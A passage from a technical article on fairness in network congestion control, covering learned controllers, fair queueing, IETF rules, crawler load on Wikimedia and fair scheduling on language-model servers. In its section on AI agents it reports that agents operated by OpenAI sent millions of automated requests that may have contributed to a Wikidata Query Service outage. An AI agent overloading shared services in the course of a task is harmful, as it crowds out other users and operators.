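| Change to the first flow | Jain's index | Changed flow (Mbps) | Unmodified flow (Mbps) |
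|---|---|---|---|
| None (two unmodified flows) | 0.901 | – | – |
| Share penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.806 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Share penalty, λ = 1 | 0.854 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Share penalty, λ = 2 | 0.876 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Share penalty, λ = 5 | 0.638 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Extra observations | 0.863 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Loss penalty of 4,000 | 0.820 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Loss penalty of 8,000 | 0.873 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Loss penalty of 16,000 | 0.832 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

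None of the modified versions of Aurora was fairer than the original. Mbrice and Liu describe moderate reward shaping as the best for fairness, but it was best only among the modified versions. The gap between 0.876 and 0.901 is small enough to be chance, given how much the runs varied. The drop to 0.638 is too large to be explained by that variation, but each row depends on a single training run. Retraining the same version from a different random starting point might change its score as much as the modifications did.

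(Mbrice and Liu also cite the Astraea paper for a Jain's index below 0.5 with two Aurora flows. Two flows can't score below 0.5, and Liao and colleagues give no index for their Aurora test.)

Every test paired a changed flow with an unmodified one, so the tests don't show how two changed flows would share. But they are a rare case of differently trained policies sharing a link. Each of the eight changed versions differed from Aurora in only one part of its training, yet all of them shared less equally with Aurora than a second Aurora did.

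The strongest share penalty produced the greediest flow. Mbrice and Liu suspect that this policy learned to speed up while it was alone, when no penalty applied, and then kept the capacity it had taken. They didn't test this explanation, and the penalty may have a more basic problem. Calculating a sender's fair share requires the link's capacity, which Mbrice and Liu estimate from the sender's own rate and sending ratio. On a shared link, these indicate little more than the sender's own throughput.

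Suppose two flows each send 200 packets per second on a link that carries 400. Neither loses packets, so each estimates the capacity at 200 and its fair share at 100. Each is then penalized for an excess of 100, although it has its fair share. A flow sending 300 is penalized for an excess of 150, and one sending 100 for an excess of 50. As published, the formula penalizes a flow for half its throughput however the link is divided. With λ at 2, the penalty only lowers the value of an extra packet per second from 10 points to 9. Astraea's reward avoids this problem because the training program has access to the link's actual capacity.

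Against Cubic, the heavier loss penalty made the clearest difference:

| First flow | Its throughput (Mbps) | Cubic's throughput (Mbps) | Harm to Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 3.03 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Share penalty, λ = 2 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Extra observations | 3.17 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Loss penalty of 8,000 | 2.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The other two changes left Cubic with even less capacity than unmodified Aurora did. Mbrice and Liu attribute this to the policies taking more when Cubic backed off.

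A harm of 0.12 may not be mild, because harm compares Cubic's throughput with what it gets alone. The table implies that a lone Cubic flow got only about 0.4 or 0.5 Mbps on links where two Aurora flows together got 3.5 Mbps, probably because the simulator drops packets at random. A second Cubic flow would have fitted into the unused capacity with hardly any harm to the first. Even the best of these versions may therefore fail a test that requires a newcomer to harm Cubic no more than another Cubic flow would.

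The heavier loss penalty also wasted capacity. The flow that used it got 0.68 Mbps less than unmodified Aurora did, but Cubic gained only 0.13 Mbps. An operator who made this change would lose more than a fifth of its throughput, mostly without benefiting anyone else.

In another test, up to four flows joined and left the link. With three or four of them active, the version with extra observations scored 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for unmodified Aurora. The test was run only once, so differences this small are weak evidence that the extra observations helped.

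### Training beside older protocols

Designers can also put older protocols on the training link. They may have to, because a new protocol rarely gets what Sivaraman and colleagues call a "flag day", when everyone switches at once. By their account, the internet hasn't had one since it adopted its current addressing protocol, IP, in 1983.

Sage learned partly from recordings of protocols competing with Cubic, with a reward for taking exactly an equal share. Its designers showed that it shared a link equally with Cubic in a two-flow test on one network. Mazilu and colleagues reproduced that result, but in their wider tests Sage left most of the link to Cubic at every buffer size except the smallest.

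Sage's two rewards may be part of the reason. In the recordings of a lone flow, a long delay means that the flow's own data is filling the queue, so slowing down improves the reward. When the flow is competing with Cubic, the same delay is a reason to maintain its rate. The policy's inputs don't include which reward applies, so it has to infer from its measurements whether it has a competitor. If it wrongly infers that it is alone, it slows down and yields capacity to Cubic.

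Sivaraman and colleagues measured how much preparing for TCP reduces a controller's performance by comparing two Remy controllers, one trained only with copies of itself and the other trained partly with TCP NewReno.

When competing with NewReno, the TCP-aware controller got 36 percent more throughput than the other design, with 37 percent less queueing delay. The trade-off was a longer queue when it competed only with copies of itself.

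Sivaraman and colleagues ran the TCP-aware controller and the other design each beside a TCP flow that switched on after five seconds and off after ten. The TCP-aware controller kept a longer queue than the other design while it was alone, but a shorter one while the TCP flow was active. Its rules had adapted to a particular competitor rather than simply becoming more aggressive. The experiment doesn't show how it would behave beside BBR, which came later.

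The number of competitors in training matters too. In another experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues designed controllers for different numbers of senders on a 15 Mbps link. When 100 senders shared the link, a controller designed for one or two caused very long queues, or repeated packet loss if the buffer was limited. A controller designed for 1 to 100 senders came close to ideal performance over most of that range, but lost throughput when there were few senders. The Astraea paper reports no such trade-off, though its tests measured how equally large numbers of flows shared capacity, not whether small numbers lost throughput.

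Senders can also have different objectives. Sivaraman and colleagues used Remy to design one controller mainly for high throughput and another mainly for low delay. When Remy designed them separately, the delay-sensitive sender had much longer delays when it shared a link with the other than when it shared one with copies of itself. When Remy designed them together, the delay-sensitive sender got both lower delay and higher throughput beside the other. The throughput-sensitive sender got lower throughput as a result, even when it ran only with copies of itself. A designer responsible for both can decide that this trade-off is worthwhile, but a company that runs only the throughput-sensitive sender loses throughput without getting any of the benefit.

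### Newer designs

Some recent designs use hand-written rules for part of the work. Mazilu and colleagues describe Jury as a response to Astraea's loss of fairness outside its training range. Jury's neural network receives only changes in loss and in relative RTT, not throughput, and outputs a range of possible rate changes. A separate rule then picks one according to how much of the bottleneck the flow seems to occupy. A large flow and a small one can therefore react differently even if the neural network gives both the same range. This addresses a weakness of Aurora, which can hardly distinguish a large share of the link from a small one.

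Mutant learns which protocol works best in the current conditions, from a pool of existing protocols its designers chose in advance, and switches between them while it runs. Pappone, Sacco and Esposito (2025) report lower delay and higher throughput than earlier learned controllers, with "negligible harm to competing flows". Those flows always face a protocol that engineers already understand, but their share of capacity still depends on how Mutant scores its options. If it scored them only on its own performance, it could choose whichever protocol takes the most capacity from Cubic flows when the buffer is shallow.

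Mazilu and colleagues wanted to test Jury and Mutant but lacked either the code or a clear procedure for reproducing the published results. They also mention ORC, which learns while running alongside BBR and avoids experiments that might do worse than BBR alone. This protects ORC's user but not necessarily the competing flows.

*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) applies the α-fairness formula to each agent's expected total reward instead of its sending rate. The agents can have different policies, but all of them train to maximise the same sum of the resulting values. To evaluate a change to one agent's policy, the training program estimates the effect on every agent and divides each gain or loss by that agent's expected reward raised to the power of α. (A small constant keeps the expected reward above zero.) If two agents expect rewards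 of 90 and 10, a gain of 1 for the poorer agent outweighs any loss of less than 9 for the richer one when α is 1, and any loss of less than 81 when α is 2.

The program updates the agents one after another in random order. Each update takes the earlier ones into account and changes the policy only slightly. Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the group's score, and that the policies it approaches are Nash equilibria. At such an equilibrium, no agent can improve *the group's* score by changing alone, but an agent that cared only about itself might still gain by defecting. This differs from the PCC game, where no sender at equilibrium could improve its own score by changing alone.

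They tested practical versions in two simulated games. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back only if enough remain. In CleanUp, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. Larger values of α generally produced more equal outcomes. In Harvest, the total number of apples was also slightly higher than with the same methods without the fairness formula. In CleanUp, the gain was minimal, and an earlier method based on proportional fairness seemed to do better. Training became unstable when α was above 1 because the score then depended heavily on the worst-off agent, so one slow learner could hold back the whole group.

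Nobody has yet shown that this works for congestion control. The method requires every agent to observe the full state of the game, which a sender on a network can't do. Giving the full state only to the critic, as Astraea does, might help, but the proof wouldn't cover it.

### Training without a common designer

Joint training needs someone who controls all the senders, at least in simulation. Liao and colleagues suggest that a network administrator could collect data from a network's computers, retrain Astraea from time to time and distribute the new model. A data centre operator could do this, but on the public internet, Google can't install a model on Netflix's servers. Even under a single administrator, old and new versions would compete during each update, and Astraea's training never pairs different versions.

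Operators could agree on a reward and train separately, but a shared reward doesn't guarantee compatible policies. The two hypothetical controllers both lower their rates linearly as delay grows, one twice as steeply as the other. Each shares capacity equally with copies of itself, so the inequality penalty is zero for both, yet one can starve the other on a slow link. Astraea's delay term would narrow the range of possible policies, but two training runs could still produce somewhat different relations between delay and rate, so the operators would have to agree on that relation too.

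Operators could also exchange finished policies and train against each other's. Astraea's training environment can already run flows with different controllers on the same link. But the policies each operator trained against would be out of date as soon as its competitors retrained. Operators would also have to be willing to publish their policies. The Sussex team could test Orca, Sage and Astraea because academics had released the trained models, but a company whose controller gets more than its share has little reason to release it.

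## Fairness enforced by the network or the platform

Operators that train their controllers separately may not need to agree on how to share capacity if the network divides it for them. Every packet passes through the router at the bottleneck, and if that router enforces the shares, a flow's share doesn't depend on how its competitors were trained.

### A separate queue for each flow

Fair queueing enforces shares by keeping a separate queue for each flow. Suppose an aggressive flow sends 150 Mbps into a 100 Mbps link while a mild flow sends 30 Mbps, all in packets of 1,500 bytes. Every 1.2 milliseconds, 15 packets arrive from the aggressive flow and three from the mild one, but the link can carry only ten.

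An ordinary router puts packets from both flows in one queue. A 200-packet queue fills in 30 milliseconds. From then on, the router drops eight of every 18 arriving packets, regardless of flow, and the rest wait 24 milliseconds. The aggressive flow gets 83 Mbps and the mild one gets 17 Mbps.

A fair-queueing router with room for 100 packets per flow handles the same traffic differently:

1. It takes one packet from each queue in turn and skips any empty queue. The mild flow's three packets leave almost at once, since each waits for at most one packet of the other flow, or 0.12 milliseconds.
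2. The other seven places go to the aggressive flow. Its queue grows by eight packets every 1.2 milliseconds and is full after 15 milliseconds.
3. After that, the router drops eight of every 15 packets from the aggressive flow, and the rest wait about 17 milliseconds.

The mild flow gets the full 30 Mbps it needs and the aggressive flow gets the remaining 70. (Real schedulers count bytes rather than packets, since a flow could otherwise gain by sending larger packets.) This is the max-min fair allocation for senders with limited needs, which *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services* (Philip, Seshan and colleagues) describes as repeated division. Each sender is entitled to an equal share, those that need less take only what they need, and the others divide the remainder equally. If a third flow with unlimited data joined the link, the mild flow would still get 30 Mbps and the other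 two would get 35 each.

With fair queueing, the aggressive flow gains no throughput by sending faster. If it doubled its rate to 300 Mbps, it would still get 70 Mbps and would lose more of its own packets. In the shared queue, the same increase would give it 91 Mbps and leave the mild flow with 9.

Fair queueing also solves the problem of the two hypothetical controllers sharing a 50 Mbps link, where A starved B because A tolerated more delay. With separate queues, each controller measures only the delay that its own packets cause. Without any change to their policies, both settle at 25 Mbps, A with a delay of 32 milliseconds and B with 16.

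Even with fair queueing, a flow that slows down because it misreads jitter as congestion still loses capacity, since the router gives its unused share to other flows. Senders also still need congestion control. In Le Boudec's example, two sources share a link of 110 kilobits per second. Fair queueing would give each source 55, but the second source's traffic must then cross a link that carries only 10, so 45 would be dropped. The total useful throughput would be 65, compared with 20 under an ordinary queue and a possible 110.

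### Limits for each customer

Internet providers sell capacity to customers, not to individual flows, and many limit each customer's rate, often with a *token bucket*. A customer on a 50 Mbps plan accumulates permission to send at that rate and can save a limited amount of unused permission for a burst. When the customer exceeds the limit, the router either drops the extra packets (*policing*) or delays them (*shaping*), which is harder to detect from outside. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention* (Brown, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) cites a study that found policing on 7 percent of the paths it measured.

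Fixed limits can waste capacity. If two customers share a 100 Mbps link and each has a limit of 50 Mbps, they never compete, but half the link is idle whenever one is offline. If the provider raises both limits to 100 Mbps, either can use the whole link, but they compete again when both are busy. Fair queueing between customers avoids this trade-off because it gives one customer's unused share to the other.

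Isolation also requires the router to keep a queue or counter for every customer and to identify the customer behind each packet. A provider can do this where the customer's line enters its network. It is much harder in the middle of the internet, where traffic from almost anyone may arrive at almost any router. The owner of a private network can avoid the problem. On the network between Google's data centres, for example, applications report how much bandwidth they need and a central program allocates it.

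Some designs avoid keeping a record of each flow at the bottleneck. Fejes, Gombos and colleagues, in *On the Incompatibility of Scalable Congestion Controls over the Internet*, tested one with the second version of BBR and DCTCP, a protocol for data centres. Both protocols can respond to the marks routers put on packets to warn of congestion, but to different degrees. If 30 percent of its packets are marked, DCTCP cuts its window by 15 percent and BBR by 10. On a 1-gigabit-per-second link with equal RTTs of 5 milliseconds, the two shared the capacity unfairly under both of the usual marking schemes, one of which mostly favoured DCTCP while the other favoured BBR.

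In the alternative design, equipment at the edge of the network gives each packet a value according to a sharing policy. When the queue gets too long, the bottleneck marks the packets with the lowest values. Flows below their fair share get no marks, so each protocol receives as many marks as it takes to hold it to its share. Even BBR and DCTCP shared capacity well under this design, except in some tests with long RTTs. The design needs support from senders and routers, which Fejes and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to using it across the internet.

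### Nine flows against one

A router that treats all flows equally may still treat their owners very unequally. Suppose one user opens nine flows on a 100 Mbps link and another opens one, and each flow can use as much capacity as it gets:

| The router divides capacity equally among | User with nine flows (Mbps) | User with one flow (Mbps) | Jain's index over flows | Jain's index over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
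| Flows | 90 | 10 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Customers | 50 | 50 | 0.36 | 1 |

In the first row, the first user can get more than 90 Mbps by opening more flows, whereas in the second row extra flows only divide the same 50 Mbps. Either policy can score as fair on Jain's index, depending on whether the index is calculated across flows or users.

Briscoe (2007) argued in *Flow Rate Fairness* that equality between flows is the wrong goal, because a user can gain by opening more flows or keeping them running longer. Briscoe compared calling equal flows fair to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, however many each person gets.

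The file-sharing service Mega uses the first method. Philip and colleagues report that it transfers a single file over several connections at once, which partly explains why it crowds out other services. They write in one place that competing services get as little as 16 percent of their fair share, and in another that they often get less than 10 percent. For comparison, the user with one flow in the table gets 20 percent of an equal share.

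Counting pairs of addresses instead of flows doesn't solve the problem, because users can cooperate. In Briscoe's example, three pairs of computers relay parts of each other's data, so that their three transfers look like nine. If a fourth pair sends one ordinary flow, equal sharing gives each cooperating pair 30 percent of the link and the fourth pair 10 percent.

Addresses are a poor guide to identity because hundreds of accounts may share one address and a sender can fake others. *Why fair sharing?* (Wroclawski, 2007) quotes a mailing-list discussion in which Sergey Gorinsky wanted to link fairness to the humans behind the traffic, but thought this would need a very different network architecture. An internet provider can identify its customers more easily because it bills them and knows which line each one uses. If a website gives each account an equal allowance and accounts are free,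 people can more easily get a larger share by opening extra accounts, including accounts for AI agents.

### Counting the congestion a customer causes

Briscoe didn't want equal rates for customers either, because splitting the link equally at every moment ignores how long each customer has been using it. He describes a refugee camp where everyone in the queue gets an equal piece of each loaf, but one person joins every queue and so gets more bread than the others.

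He proposed counting the congestion that each customer causes, measured as the amount of their data that routers drop or mark. For example, suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that carries 450. The line drops 10 percent, so in half a second the first user causes 10 kilobits of congestion and the second causes 15. When no line is full, nobody's count rises, however much they send.

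Providers could include a monthly allowance of congestion in a flat-rate plan. If the loss rate is the same, a user who sends 90 Mbps for ten seconds uses as much of the allowance as one who sends 10 Mbps for 90 seconds. Splitting the traffic into nine flows makes no difference. Users could decide which transfers to use their allowance on.

This approach ties a customer's share to what they pay. Briscoe accepted that and argued that groups could apply other rules internally. A university could, for instance, buy capacity at the market rate and divide it equally among its students. His claim that no other form of fairness can do better relies on a theorem about the total benefit to users. Someone who cares more about the worst-off user than about the total has no reason to accept that standard.

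Enforcing the allowance is also technically difficult, because the sender's provider has to do it but information about congestion reaches the receiver first. Briscoe favoured a protocol called re-ECN, in which senders declare the congestion they expect on the path. By his own account, its specification still had a known vulnerability in mid-2007.

### How often protocols compete at all

Brown and colleagues hypothesized in 2023 that competition between congestion controls is no longer the main factor in how much bandwidth flows get in any common situation. In their view, the unfairness that researchers measure in laboratories may rarely matter if providers already isolate their customers.

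For two protocols to compete, their flows have to share part of a path, that part has to be the bottleneck, and their packets have to wait in the same queue. Brown and colleagues give several reasons why this combination should be rare:

- Many providers upgrade the links between networks to keep them no more than 60 to 70 percent full, which leaves the customer's own access line as the likeliest bottleneck.
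- Most flows are too short for congestion control to affect their rate.
- Most data is video, which needs only a limited rate. Even streaming a video game takes no more than 20 to 30 Mbps.
- Mobile networks already isolate their users from each other.

They distinguish this kind of competition from congestion in general. When Netflix traffic overloaded its connections to the American provider Comcast in 2014, the links were too small for the total demand, and a different congestion control algorithm wouldn't have helped.

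To look for competition, the researchers took 9,894 speed tests that users ran in June 2023. They excluded 5,761 for having too few data points, 4,008 because the sending or receiving program had limited the rate, and 90 that seemed to come from mobile networks. This left 35, less than 1 percent of the tests with enough data, and most of these had few sudden changes in throughput.

The small number is weak evidence, partly because the filters are strict. A test counted as limited by the program if the program limited it at any time during the transfer. It counted as mobile if the RTT varied by at least 100 milliseconds, which a Cubic flow filling a deep buffer can also cause. Brown and colleagues call the data inconclusive. They propose a more direct method, in which a probe flow varies its rate in a regular pattern to see whether other traffic responds. On an emulated 48 Mbps link, the response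 was clearly stronger when the other traffic was a long Reno or BBR flow than when it was video, short flows or a fixed-rate stream.

Other researchers think flows have more opportunity to compete for capacity. Philip, Ware and colleagues (2021) point to measurements of congestion on links between providers, which carry thousands of flows. Fejes and colleagues expect faster home and mobile connections to move bottlenecks from the access line to the routers that combine many customers' traffic. Brown and colleagues, however, cite a study of links between American access providers and other networks that found no widespread, lasting congestion.

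The paper on congestion safety audits contradicts the hypothesis more directly. According to Philip and colleagues, most internet providers do little to manage congestion between users and forward packets in order of arrival. They also say that no one has measured how fairly flows share the disputed links in the core of the internet, partly because outsiders have no access to those links. Justine Sherry of Carnegie Mellon University co-wrote both papers.

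Even if providers isolate every customer, the members of a household still share one queue. A family with a 300 Mbps line may never notice, since a high-definition film needs at most about 50 Mbps. On a slower line, the two services' congestion controls determine how capacity is divided, and one person's file transfer can ruin another's video call. Brown and colleagues point out that a home router with fair queueing could prevent this cheaply.

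### Steering learners with signals

A platform can also try to influence senders' choices. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) tests this on Q-learners in the Braess network, where selfish route choices raise the average travel time from 1.5 to 2.

Before each trip, a central program shows every agent one of several signals. Each agent keeps a separate set of estimates for each signal, so the signal determines which set the agent uses. The signals have no fixed meaning, and the agents don't have to obey them. But if an agent rates "up" best under one signal and "cross" best under another, the program can get it to go up by showing the first.

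When an agent would cross whichever signal it sees, the program can choose the signal that will discourage it most. Suppose the agent expects crossing to take 1.5 under one signal and 1.9 under another, and the trip takes 2. At the experiment's learning rate of 0.1, the first estimate would rise to 1.55 and the second only to 1.91, so showing the first signal discourages crossing more.

Carissimo and colleagues ran this with 100 to 900 agents for 10,000 steps, 40 times per setting. With 93 signals, average travel times were very close to the optimum. With three signals, they were about the same as with none, and random signals made them worse. Signals that never change have no effect, because an agent then uses only one set of estimates and learns as if it had no signal.

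The central program needs to know every agent's estimates, which no network operator could observe in independently built senders. It also tries to mislead the agents into believing that crossing is worse than it is. Carissimo and colleagues warn that the same method could serve goals other than shorter travel times.

Signals may not steer every kind of learner either. They suspect that signals can't steer no-regret learners, which end up at the Nash equilibrium in this game. PCC Vivace has a no-regret guarantee, so signals might not steer it either, though nobody has tested this. Fair queueing doesn't require senders to learn in a particular way.

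### What the IETF asks of a new protocol

Where routers don't enforce shares, the remaining option is to check protocols before they spread. According to Duke and Fairhurst, the IETF's central question is whether a new congestion control algorithm could harm other flows at the same bottleneck more than the existing standards do. Harm includes added delay and packet loss as well as lost capacity.

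The evaluation has to include an ordinary first-come queue, so good results with fair queueing alone aren't enough. It also has to cover how short and long flows affect each other and confirm that senders back off when they stop receiving feedback. A protocol meant only for a data centre or similar network may not have to meet all these criteria.

A protocol for general use can get only experimental status until there is evidence from internet-scale use. Operators shouldn't make an experimental protocol their default, and should use it only where they are measuring its effects and can switch it off. The summary of each specification has to state whether the IETF considers the protocol safe for the internet and where the IETF advises against using it.

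These rules would be awkward to apply to a learned controller. A programmer can implement Cubic from its formula, but a description of a policy's reward and training doesn't determine how the policy will behave, so the specification would probably have to include the trained network itself. Each retraining would then produce a new controller to review, and an operator that retrains every month could hardly wait for each review.

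### Who can enforce the rules

IETF approval is voluntary. Ware and colleagues note that BBRv3 still has to coexist better with Cubic before it can become a standard. Even so, Google already runs it on all of its sites.

According to Philip and colleagues, large services have some reason to restrain themselves, because they want their competitors to do the same and they dislike bad publicity. Google revised BBR after researchers and the press criticised it, but Mega hadn't fixed its behaviour when the paper was written. A competitor could sue or a regulator could impose fines, but either would have to show what standard the service had violated. Philip and colleagues knew of no public dispute of this kind between services.

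They propose that services carry out *congestion safety audits*, modelled on security audits. A service would set itself a fairness goal and a minimum standard, test each change to its software against them, and keep the results. For example, it might promise to fix the problem within 180 days if its traffic pushes another service below 25 percent of that service's fair share under conditions that others can reproduce. In the table, the user with one flow gets only 20 percent of their fair share, so a service that opened the other nine flows would fail this standard.

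An operator of a learned controller could run such tests after every retraining, but each service chooses its own standard. An audit can document a company's efforts, but it doesn't give a company like Mega a reason to make any.

Fejes and colleagues doubt that checking protocols will be enough. They argue that as long as end hosts control how capacity is shared, it will be very hard to design a new protocol that is fair to the old ones. They also think that a rule against ever harming existing protocols slows progress unnecessarily. If the network enforced fair shares, designers could experiment more freely.

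Their own experiment gives only limited support to such a general claim, because DCTCP was designed for data centres and neither protocol was meant to compete with the other. Remy's TCP-aware controller, which shared fairly with NewReno, is a counterexample, at least on the kind of network it was designed for. BBR is better evidence for their argument, because after ten years of revisions it still doesn't always share fairly with Cubic. But a company can change its own senders whenever it likes, whereas enforcing shares across the internet would require many network operators to change their routers, including some whose customers have never complained.

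## AI agents drawing on shared services

A website or a provider of language models is better placed to enforce fair shares than the internet is, because one organisation owns the servers and decides which requests to answer first. But the agents that send the requests are much like separately trained controllers, because their builders mostly don't coordinate and an agent usually can't see how much the others are requesting. Cubic or BBR still controls the flows that carry these requests, but agents add a second place where demand can exceed capacity, the server at the end of the path.

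### From packets to requests

| | Flows on a link | Agents on a website or programming interface | Agents on a language-model server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Bits per second, nearly constant | Processor time, database access, bandwidth | Processor time and memory on GPUs |
| Sign of congestion | Delay, packet loss | Slow answers, timeouts, refusals | Waiting time, refusals, sometimes price |
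| Possible responses | Slow down or speed up | Wait, retry, open more sessions, go elsewhere | The same, or send shorter requests |
| What the operator can count | Flows, customers | Requests, agents, accounts, owners | The same, and the amount of text |

A server's capacity is harder to define than a link's. A 1,500-byte packet always takes the same time to send over a given link, but one web request may fetch a stored page in a millisecond and the next may start a database search that runs for a minute. Two agents that send equal numbers of requests can therefore use very different shares of the server's capacity.

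Refusals are clearer than packet loss, because a server can return an error code that means "too many requests". But the same code may mean either that the server is overloaded or that the client has used up a fixed quota on a nearly idle server. Slowing down helps other clients only if the server is overloaded.

Suppose a server fails a fraction p of the requests it receives, and every client retries until it succeeds. Each task then takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, so if half the requests fail, the server receives twice as many requests as it would without failures. The extra load causes more requests to fail. A query that times out may also use as much processor time as one that succeeds, much as a packet in Le Boudec's example uses capacity on one link before the next link drops it. A client can avoid adding to the overload by doubling its waiting time after every failure, as TCP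 does when acknowledgements stop. An agent doesn't have to do this, and may open more sessions instead.

The choice of which unit gets an equal share matters at least as much here as it does for flows. Suppose one owner runs nine agents through three accounts, another runs one agent through one account, and the service can answer 100 requests per second. Equal shares per agent give the owners 90 and 10 requests per second, equal shares per account give them 75 and 25, and equal shares per owner give them 50 each.

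### What site operators have measured

The most detailed public figures come from the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used for downloading images and videos had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, and attributes the growth largely to programs that collect images for training AI models.

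Bots accounted for about 35 percent of Wikimedia's page views but at least 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores in data centres near them. Crawlers read everything, including pages that nobody has opened for months, which have to be fetched from a core data centre. If both percentages cover the same traffic, a bot's page view causes on average about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's. A limit on the number of requests would not account for most of this difference.

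The growth in crawler traffic also uses up spare capacity. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of a 1980 debate. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled, and some of its connections were full for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say their systems should normally cope with such an event, but the higher base load from crawlers leaves less room for it.

A Wikipedia editor who writes as HaeB objected that Wikimedia was partly at fault. It had offered no public bulk copy of its media files for over a decade, so even considerate crawler operators had to fetch them one at a time. Mueller replied that bots also scrape material that is available in bulk, because their operators want one tool that works on every site.

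Smaller sites have less spare capacity. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* describes a research database that ran on two virtual processors and was getting about a million requests a day, or 12 per second on average, by the end of September 2025. The server timed out and had to be restarted. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, dates the first isolated reports of similar trouble at online museum and library collections to late 2024.

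Estimates for the whole web come mainly from companies that sell tools for identifying visitors. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) also cites 51Degrees data showing that visits by AI harvesting bots rose by more than 60 percent in a year. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports DataDome's figure of a 41.5 percent rise in AI agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026. These companies gain customers when bots seem threatening, and their counts may miss bots that imitate browsers well. Some widely repeated figures are also hard to use because they give growth only as a multiple of another growth rate. *New report claims bot traffic is growing 6.5 times faster* (Hale, 2026) compares the growth of AI traffic with that of human traffic, but 6.5 times a human growth rate of 2 percent is only 13 percent.

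At 60 percent a year, visits would double about every 18 months. This extrapolation could fail if sites block more bots or if companies finish collecting what they want. Most of the measured load comes from crawlers, which follow links by a fixed program. Agents that choose what to request based on a task are a newer and less well-measured part of the traffic. None of these figures measures how separately built agents share a busy site's capacity.

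### Four days in May

An outage of the Wikidata Query Service shows how hard it can be to find out who is using a shared service. The service, which lets anyone search Wikimedia's database of facts, was overloaded from 7 to 11 May 2026, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out. Six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

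Engineers first set limits using a sample of one request in 128, which missed a scraper that they found four days later by reading the logs directly. Clients appear in such a sample in proportion to how many requests they send, so a client that sends few queries may hardly appear, even if each query puts a heavy load on the servers. That could explain the miss, though a scraper that spread its requests over many addresses would also be hard to spot. The first limits blocked some legitimate users too. The rate of timeouts returned to normal once engineers blocked the scraper, according to the incident's task on Phabricator (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation's public issue tracker.

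In October, Wikimedia said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent millions of automated requests to its sites and hundreds of thousands of queries to this service. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports Wikimedia's statement that this traffic may have contributed to the outage. In its own account of the incident, Wikimedia blames "aggressive web scrapers" without naming OpenAI. The service was also already fragile, because it depends on database software that its developers abandoned in 2018. The outage is good evidence that automated traffic can crowd out other users, but it remains unclear how much of the damage AI agents did.

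Wikidata also has something like a congestion signal. Editing bots can set a limit on system delay, called *maxlag*, and the server refuses their requests when the delay exceeds it. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*, the site starts to slow down bots that respect this setting when the query service is more than ten minutes behind for a sustained period. In late March and early April 2026, the delay stayed high for days, and requests from these bots always failed.

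Something similar happens to Astraea when it shares a deep buffer with Cubic. The signal stops the programs that respond to it, but the delay continues if other clients are causing it. It is unclear whether other clients caused the delay in April. Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) describes an earlier overload in which the site was due to tell editing bots to slow down, although engineers saw no blatantly abusive traffic with their usual tools.

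Wikimedia has since tried to give clients a reason to identify themselves. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) announces low limits on anonymous API requests starting in March and higher limits for identified clients starting in April. Community-approved bots are exempt when they log in. About a third of requests were unidentified when Wikimedia announced the change.

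Rate limits can affect people who cause little of the load. Magdinier (2026), in *Wikidata rate limiting and reconciliation service*, describes errors and incomplete results among users of OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data. In a 2024 survey, 44 percent of OpenRefine users said they used its link to Wikidata. The errors appeared around the time of Wikidata's new limits, but this doesn't prove that the limits caused them.

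### Fair shares of a language-model server

Fair scheduling is more advanced for the language models that agents use than for websites. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Its server handles several requests together in a batch, which is limited to the number of tokens that fit in the GPU's memory. Many servers take requests in order of arrival, so a client that sends more requests gets more of the capacity, just as a network flow with more data in flight does.

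Fair queueing doesn't transfer directly. A router knows the length of a packet before sending it, but a server doesn't know how long an answer will be until the model has finished it. An output token also costs more than an input token, because the model can read input tokens in parallel but has to write output tokens one after another. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, therefore designed the *Virtual Token Counter* (VTC), which charges clients while the answer is being written:

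1. The server keeps a counter for each client, starting at zero.
2. When the batch has room, the server finds the client with the lowest counter among those with requests waiting. It adds that client's oldest request to the batch and adds the number of input tokens to the counter. It repeats this until the next request doesn't fit.
3. For every output token the model writes, the server adds 2 to the client's counter.
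4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises its counter to the lowest one among the waiting clients, unless it is already higher.

Suppose client A's requests have 200 input and 100 output tokens, and client B's have five times as many of each. If output tokens count double, a request from A counts as 200 + 2 × 100 = 400 units of service, and one from B counts as 2,000. If both always have requests waiting, the server completes about five of A's requests for each of B's to give them equal service. Alternating between them request by request would give B five times as much service as A.

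The fourth step stops clients from saving up unused service. If A returns after being idle with a counter of 10,000 while B's is at 70,000, then without this step A would get every free place in the batch until it had used up the difference, which would take 150 requests. When Sheng and colleagues left this step out, the server favoured a client that had been idle earlier.

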